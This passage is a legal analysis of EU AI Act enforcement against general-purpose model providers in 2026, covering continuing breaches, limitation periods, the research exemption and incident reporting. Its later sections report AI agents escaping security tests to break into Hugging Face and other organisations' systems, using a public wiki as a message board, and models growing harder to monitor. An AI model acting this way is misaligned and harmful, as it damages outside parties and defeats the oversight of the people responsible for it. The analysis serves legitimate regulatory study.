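Many duties under the Act are continuous, so a breach that began in the first year could easily have lasted into the second. The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until the end of its use, and expects the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout. If a company launched a model with an inadequate safeguard in November 2025 and still offers it unchanged in October 2026, it is still breaching Article 55. Article 49 of the Charter doesn't protect the company for the period after 2 August 2026, because it could have improved the safeguard or withdrawn the model before fines became possible.

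The training-data summaries that every provider must publish are a real example. The think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI had released new models since August 2025 without meaningful summaries. By 7 August 2026, all three had published at least some, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland. But the Lab believed that 20 models still had no summary, not counting those with the later deadline of August 2027.

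If the AI Accountability Lab is right, the providers of those 20 models were in breach when the Commission's powers began, and the Commission could fine them for the time since then. A provider that published an adequate summary in June 2026 had ended its breach before those powers began. Some of the 20 cases are debatable. The Lab noted that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for GPT-5.6 Sol if the model is based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

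Duties to report by a deadline are harder to classify. A company that reported an incident two months late, in June 2026, ended its breach when it filed the report. If it never filed one, the Commission would say that the breach continues. The company could answer that it committed the breach once, when it missed the deadline, and that only the effects continue. This answer seems weak, because a long delay would hardly end the duty to report "without undue delay".

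For incidents shortly before fines became possible in August 2026, the date the report was due can matter more than the date of the incident. If a company learned on 30 July that attackers had used its model in a serious cyberattack, the Code gave it until 4 August to report. Failing to report by then would be a new omission after fines became possible, even though the attack came earlier.

The duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model raises the same issue. The Commission expected companies already training such a model on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks. According to an overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it is "highly plausible" that fines for infringing the Act extend to this duty. A company that still hasn't notified the Commission therefore can't safely assume that its breach ended on 16 August 2025.

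#### How long did the breach last?

The duration of a breach affects the size of the fine. A breach from 1 October 2025 to 1 December 2026 lasts 14 months, but only the last four fall after the Commission's power to fine began in August 2026. The Commission should probably count only those four.

Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights support this. In *Veeber (No. 2)* (2003), the Court ruled against Estonia because its courts had convicted a man of a continuing tax offence partly for acts that were not yet criminal in his circumstances. In *Rohlena* (2015), a man had abused his wife before and after the Czech Republic created a specific offence of domestic abuse. The Court accepted a single conviction for the whole period because the earlier acts had already been punishable under other provisions. *Veeber* seems closer to the position of a provider whose breaches in the first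 year were unlawful, because the Commission could not fine the provider for them at the time.

In its decision, the Commission could still describe the earlier months to explain how the breach arose. The company would have grounds to object if those months visibly increased the fine.

### The eight days before the Procedural Regulation

The European Commission's Procedural Regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 21 July 2026 and entered into force 20 days later, on 10 August. From 2 to 9 August, the Commission therefore had the power to fine providers but not yet the detailed rules for using it.

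This does little to help a company that broke the Act on 5 August. The duty and the fine both applied that day, so Article 49 doesn't prevent a fine, and the Commission can follow the new procedure in a case it opens later. The company might argue that the Commission's power to fine was incomplete until it had put in place the procedural safeguards that Article 101(6) requires. At most, this would mean that the Commission couldn't conduct a fining case during those eight days, and it sent its first formal requests for information only after the Regulation had entered into force.

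Interim measures are different, because the Commission's power to order them before proceedings comes from the Procedural Regulation itself. The Commission could not have used that power on 5 August to keep a dangerous model off the market, but it could already request under Article 93 that the provider restrict or withdraw it.

### Old documents as evidence

Article 49 limits what the Commission may punish but not how old the evidence can be. Neither the AI Act nor the Procedural Regulation sets an earliest date for documents in a fining case. An old report can therefore help prove a later or continuing breach, as long as the facts in it are still relevant.

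Suppose a company launches a model on 16 March 2026. The company writes in its Model Report that it has not tested its biological-weapons filter on questions that users upload as images. The model is still on sale in October, when experts working for the Commission find that most such questions get past the filter. The Commission wants to fine the company for failing to mitigate the risk since 2 August.

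The experts' results show that the filter was inadequate in October. The March report shows that the company had known about the missing test for more than four months when fines became possible. Those months probably don't count towards the duration of the punishable breach, but they make negligence easier to prove, because the company had plenty of time to run the test.

The Commission also has to show that what the March report describes was still true in the later period. If the company had rebuilt its filter in June, the report would describe a safeguard that no longer existed. The six-monthly update that the Code normally requires, due here in September 2026, would show whether the weakness remained. If the company sent no update because the model hadn't changed, that would suggest that the March report was still accurate, though the Commission would need to check the filter separately.

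The AI Office didn't need a power of compulsion to receive a report that a signatory chose to send, even before its monitoring task under Article 89 applied. Even if a company objects to the timing, the Office can request the report again under Article 91. The assurance of good faith during the first year doesn't cover evidence of later breaches.

### How long does the Commission have?

Article 10 of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation gives the Commission five years from the day of the conduct to fine a provider. If the conduct is continuing or repeated, the five years start only when it ends. A model with a weak safeguard could therefore stay on the market for six years without the limitation period starting.

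Once the limitation period is running, the Commission can restart it by taking a step in its investigation. Requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings all count. An invitation restarts the period even if the company refuses to attend. Sending a Model Report to the AI Office doesn't restart it, because the company, not the Commission, takes that step.

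It is less clear whether informal technical compliance dialogues restart the period. They aren't on the list, but the list isn't exhaustive, and "any action" for the purpose of an investigation counts. The Commission could argue that its detailed questions served an investigation, while the provider would say they were part of ordinary supervision. In competition law, an investigative step interrupts the period only when the authority notifies at least one of the companies involved. Article 10 contains no such condition, so a provider might not know that the period had restarted, although a court would probably expect more than an internal memo.

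Even with repeated restarts, the Commission loses the power to fine after ten years, plus any time its decision was before the EU courts. The table continues the example of the untested filter and assumes that the company repairs the filter on 30 November 2026.

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2026 | The company launches the model and sends its Model Report | The duties apply, but no fine does |
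| 2 August 2026 | Article 101 begins to apply | The company can incur a fine if the breach continues |
| 12 October 2026 | The AI Office requests information | The five years have not begun, because the breach continues |
| 30 November 2026 | The company repairs the filter | The five years begin on the next working day |
| 15 March 2027 | The Commission invites the company to a structured dialogue | The five years begin again |
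| Mid-March 2032 | The Commission has taken no further step | It can no longer fine the company |
| Early December 2036 | Ten years have passed since the repair | The Commission can't fine the company even if it restarted the period after 2027 |

Article 11 gives the Commission a separate period of five years to collect a fine, starting on the day its decision becomes final, for example because the company did not challenge it in time. Any step to enforce payment restarts this period, and it pauses while the company has been given time to pay or a court has suspended enforcement. Article 11 has no ten-year limit, so a company can't count on avoiding payment by waiting.

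These rules can't settle whether a breach from the first year is punishable. The Commission might point out that Article 10 covers conduct from the previous five years and makes no exception for November 2025. But Article 10 only sets a time limit for using the power in Article 101. It is part of an implementing regulation, so it can't extend that power to conduct that the Act leaves out.

### Models from before August 2025

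A company whose model was on the market before 2 August 2025 has an even better defence for its earlier conduct, because Article 111(3) gives it until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Article 111*). In *Toshiba* (2012), the Court of Justice held that EU competition law did not cover a cartel's effects in the Czech Republic before the country joined the EU in 2004, even though the authority opened its case after accession. The Commission should likewise fine the provider of an older model only for breaches from 2 August 2027 onwards.

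It may be difficult to tell which models are old enough for the 2027 deadline. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and applies the 2027 deadline to that model throughout its life. A company could therefore release a much more capable version in 2026 and claim that it is still the model it launched in May 2025. The company's own documents would help test that claim. The training summaries from Anthropic and Mistral AI, for instance, give the dates individual models reached the market, according to the AI Accountability Lab. If a company had described the 2026 version in its Model Report as the product of a new pre-training run, it could hardly claim the later deadline.

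Records about an older model can also serve as evidence in a case about a newer one. Suppose a company found in an April 2025 test that users could bypass its filter by writing in code, and then put the same filter on a model it launched in October 2025. The test results would show that the company knew of the weakness, although it had no duty under the Act when it ran the test. The AI Office could request the results under Article 91 to assess the October model. If the Office wanted them only for a case about the older model, the company could object that there was no compliance to assess before August 2027.

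Gaps in old records won't always prove a breach, even after that date. The European Commission doesn't require companies to retrain older models, or make them unlearn data, if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. Companies must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary. A company that admits it no longer knows which websites it copied in 2022 may therefore be following the Commission's guidelines.

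## What has the AI Office done with what it was told since August 2026?

By 6 December 2026, the AI Office had sent formal requests for more information to dozens of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission had not announced fining proceedings, preliminary findings or a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model. No published account shows the AI Office using a Framework, Model Report or incident report as evidence against the company that sent it. But the first cases may open soon, and they would concern incidents that the companies themselves disclosed to the Commission.

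### The incidents of July 2026

In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Soares reported that OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission.

The Commission heard about both incidents from the companies. On 31 July, Foo, reporting for Reuters, quoted a senior official as saying that the two providers had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public". OpenAI must have done so by 22 July, because the press was covering its admission by then, in an article linked in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Anthropic went public on 30 July. It had stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23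 July and warned the affected organisations on 27 July, according to Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

A private briefing isn't necessarily a serious incident report under Article 55. The official told Foo that both companies would send more information, and that the Commission might then "follow up more formally". OpenAI also reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office under the Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but the date of that report isn't public. For Anthropic, the press accounts mention only the briefing.

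### The first requests for information

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests of 24 August in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In one set of questions, on safety and security, the Commission asked how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

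The other set of questions was about copyright and transparency, and went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission could see those gaps without reading any report sent under the Code. Some later accounts, including Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), give "more than 30" as the total number of companies that received requests. Euractiv gives that figure for the copyright questions, so the number of companies that had to answer the safety questions remains unknown.

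Virkkunen also said that the Commission had not asked every provider, because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them in the preceding months. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Informal dialogue therefore seems to have spared some companies a formal request in August. The Commission had led signatories to expect a similar advantage, but Virkkunen linked it to dialogue and didn't mention the Code. A signatory that had only sent its reports may therefore not have had this advantage.

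A company that ignored a first request for information would be taking a considerable risk of a fine. Euractiv wrote that a company risks a fine only if it fails to answer a follow-up request, but Article 91 of the Act mentions no second request.

### From dialogue to formal questions

The Commission's tone hardened in September. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen). A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

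The Commission had previously refused to say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. On 12 October, Inside IT reported that Virkkunen had named both in an interview with European news agencies and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Two days later, Euronews called the matter an investigation in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office sent its requests after judging the documents insufficient.

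The Inside IT report shows that the requests had gone out by 12 October. Faisal dates them to 14 October, but that was the date of the Euronews article and of a speech by Virkkunen in Dublin. Virkkunen named no companies in the speech, and the topics she listed (security, external evaluation and monitoring) are those of the August requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic were probably among the companies that did not receive questions in August, and the AI Office probably moved from dialogue to formal requests within about seven weeks. The Commission has not confirmed this, and the two companies may have received the August questions.

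In November, the Commission asked both companies for more detail. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

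The question about changed practices may matter most for a fine. The break-ins happened in July, so the Commission would probably need a breach that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that the company left in place. If a company answers that it rebuilt its test environment in September, it shows that it responded, but it also tells the Commission that the old environment may have been in use until then.

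### Has the Commission opened a case?

The Commission had not opened proceedings by 6 December. A request for information only collects evidence, and the Commission can send one without ever taking the separate decision to open proceedings.

Some outlets confused the two in October. *EU ermittelt* (2026), by the German IT company ctsd, reported that the Commission was starting formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. It also connected the case to a different security breach at Hugging Face, from June 2024. Euronews called it an "investigation", which is fair in the everyday sense, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the Commission has opened a fining case.

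On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes the Commission's answer that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Both accounts can be true, since officials can prepare a case while they read the replies.

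There is also no public sign that the Commission has used its power to evaluate a model under Article 92. Cornelißen reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. But ENISA is separate from the Commission, and Cornelißen does not describe the tests as evaluations under the Act.

### Which incidents did the companies report?

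More incidents came to light in September, and it's less clear whether the AI Office received formal reports about them.

| Incident | Became public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | Yes, according to Euractiv |
| Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems | 30 July | Not confirmed, though Anthropic briefed the Commission |
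| OpenAI agents used a German-language wiki as a message board | 5 September | Disputed |
| OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software | 11 September | None by 18 September, according to the Commission |
| A Google model accessed three companies' systems | 18 September | Not publicly known |

Two press accounts differ on whether OpenAI filed an incident report about the wiki. According to Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki.

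Euractiv's version seems more reliable, because it is later and distinguishes between the Hugging Face, wiki and RubyGems incidents. The Commission may have meant the Hugging Face report when it confirmed on 7 September that it had a report from OpenAI. Or OpenAI may have sent information about the wiki that the Commission did not count as a formal report. Neither the Commission nor OpenAI has published a document that would settle the matter.

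The date of the report is also uncertain, since Regnier declined to say when it had arrived. Cornelißen, citing The Next Web, writes that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki incident for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. If that incident was reportable, a delay of several weeks would be hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". In the separate Hugging Face case, the Commission heard before the public did.

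Regnier did say that the Commission sees a report as "not just a tick-box" and expects companies to be precise about the measures they intend to take. A company that does this commits itself in writing to specific measures, and the AI Office can later check whether it took them.

### Does the duty to report cover tests before release?

Even OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident may have gone beyond what the law requires. Hennis (2026) raised this possibility on 8 September in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Herbosch (2026), writing with Hannes Bastians for the legal site Lawfare, concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The disagreement is about what counts as a "serious incident" and whether the Act applies to internal tests at all.

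#### What makes an incident serious

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

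Breaking into another company's computers isn't on the list. On a strict reading, the Hugging Face incident was reportable only if it caused one of these harms, the most plausible one being serious harm to property. On the broader reading used by the AI Office and the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches also count, and the Code expressly includes breaches by the model itself.

The Hugging Face break-in easily fits the broader definition, but the wiki and RubyGems incidents are less clear. OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, which would hardly be a breach. The security researchers who exposed the incident say the agents also tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. That would be at least an attempted attack, though a failed attempt may be a near miss rather than a serious incident.

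Under the Code, a signatory may have to update its Model Report even after a near miss. So even if OpenAI was right not to file an incident report about RubyGems, it may still have owed the AI Office an update. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI sent one.

#### The research exemption

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models from the Act until the models are placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The July incidents happened during tests, and Constantin reports that lawyers told Euronews the exemption therefore puts them outside the Commission's powers. On this view, a company has nothing to report under Article 55, however much damage a test causes.

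That argument depends on which model the company was testing. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a model reaches the market, and companies keep testing their models long after that. Faisal says the Anthropic models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model. If Anthropic was already offering Opus 4.7 in the EU when the test took place, the exemption doesn't cover that test. The case for exempting a test of the unreleased model is much stronger.

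According to Faisal, Commission officials take the view that, for unreleased models, the exemption no longer protects a company once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. This makes sense as policy, since the public has the same interest in knowing about a break-in whether or not the model was on sale. But Article 2(8) exempts an activity, and it doesn't say that the exemption lapses if the activity goes wrong.

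The last sentence of Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. This may help the Commission, because an agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world. But Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

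Recital 115 is probably the Commission's best textual support for a duty to report serious incidents before release. It says a provider should report if "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, and the word "development" would mean little if the duty began only at release. The duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model can also arise during training, so the Act already imposes at least one duty before release. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even models a company never releases publicly may fall under the Act.

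A court would probably want clearer wording than a recital before upholding a large fine. The duty to report an incident during internal testing seems fairly secure for a model already on the EU market, but a company has the stronger textual argument against that duty if it has not released the model and may never do so.

If the company later releases the model, the exemption would no longer protect it. It would then have to assess the model's systemic risks under Article 55, and an earlier escape from a test would be highly relevant to that assessment. This may be close to the theory the Commission is considering. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would still have to explain why a duty to assess risks applied to research, unless it based the case on released models.

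#### What the Code adds

Signatories have promised more than the Act clearly requires. In Commitment 9 of the safety chapter, they agree to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The Commission considers that lifecycle to start with the main training run, so it includes tests before release.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so they would find it awkward to tell the AI Office that incidents in testing are outside its remit. But the Code can't extend the Act to activities that Article 2(8) excludes. If a court held that Article 55 doesn't cover such tests, there would be no infringement to punish. If it held that Article 55 does cover them, having signed would make it harder for either company to plead that it hadn't known what the Office expected.

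A company that never signed the Code, such as Meta, could rely on the research exemption without contradicting anything it had promised. Signing may therefore lead a company to disclose more about incidents in testing without adding to what the law can punish. The Commission would still have the reports and could search them for evidence of a different infringement.

### RubyGems and the decision to stay silent

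The RubyGems incident is the clearest known case in which the AI Office had to learn about an OpenAI incident from someone else. The agents targeted the registry in May, and independent researchers published their findings on 11 September. A week later, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. By then the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

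Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since the one known incident it reported, Hugging Face, was also the most serious. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, make the broader point that companies currently decide for themselves how, when and what to report.

If a company reports a borderline incident, the AI Office will learn about it and may find other problems. Staying silent exposes the company to a fine only if somebody discovers the incident and the Commission can show that it was serious enough to report.

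In this invented example, a company saves money by not reporting an incident. Reporting it would raise the chance of a EUR 100 million fine for poor security by 4 percentage points, an expected cost of EUR 4 million. If the company stays silent, there is a 25% chance that outsiders discover the incident. It would then face the same EUR 4 million expected cost, plus a 20% chance of a separate EUR 40 million fine for not reporting, which adds EUR 8 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore 25% of EUR 12 million, or EUR 3 million.

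Now suppose the Commission publishes a clear definition, and the chance that a discovered incident counts as reportable rises from 20% to 80%. Staying silent would then cost the company EUR 9 million, so it should report. The Commission could therefore improve reporting by defining which incidents count, without promising anyone protection or a reduced fine. It would have to be confident that the courts would accept its definition.

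The RubyGems case doesn't prove that OpenAI reasoned this way. The company may not have known in May what its agents were doing, and it said in September that it could not confirm the alleged attack. Or it may have sincerely judged the incident too minor to report. Fear of a fine is a particularly weak explanation for its silence in May, because the Commission's power to fine didn't begin until more than two months later.

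OpenAI's other conduct is also mixed evidence of whether it was trying to keep information from the Commission. It reported the Hugging Face incident, where the potential liability was greatest, but that incident would have been hard to hide. On 16 September it published a blog post that disclosed more cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. Officials can use blog posts as evidence too, so a company determined to keep evidence from the Commission would be unlikely to publish this.

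What happened afterwards may influence other companies more than OpenAI's motives do. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed to the Commission in July have led to formal requests and may soon lead to the first proceedings under the Act. The unreported RubyGems incident has led to bad publicity and questions for OpenAI, but no separate formal step is publicly known. This is probably because the disclosed incidents were more serious. Even so, a lawyer advising on the next borderline incident will notice that the disclosed incidents led to more legal trouble.

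Virkkunen may have added to that caution in her October interview. Asked about industry warnings that AI could one day wipe out humanity, she replied that they might be marketing, but that a company should not put its own system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. She was talking about public statements, not Model Reports. But signatories have to describe serious risks in their Model Reports, and they could easily conclude that frank language will count against them.

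### Has any known step relied on a report under the Code?

The AI Office is not publicly known to have used information given under the Code to fine a company. The closest case is its decision in October that the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic were insufficient. The Office evidently read what the companies had given it voluntarily, found gaps and used its formal powers to fill them. A Model Report could lead to a request for evidence in the same way.

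But nobody has said what those documents were. Constantin writes that the companies had "handed over" documents, whereas Faisal refers to documents they had published about the incidents. They could have been technical accounts published online, notes from the July briefings or parts of a Model Report. They are less likely to have been serious incident reports, because those are mandatory.

The November question about monitoring overlaps more directly with the Code. Signatories should already disclose in their Model Reports if a model's written reasoning has become harder for humans to read. The reports from OpenAI and Anthropic may have included too little about this, or officials may have wanted an answer that the company could be fined for if it was misleading. The question may also have come from press coverage, without anyone consulting the reports.

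In the open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups urge the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. If the Commission opens proceedings, outsiders may not learn what role the companies' reports play, because preliminary findings go to the company and the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish them.
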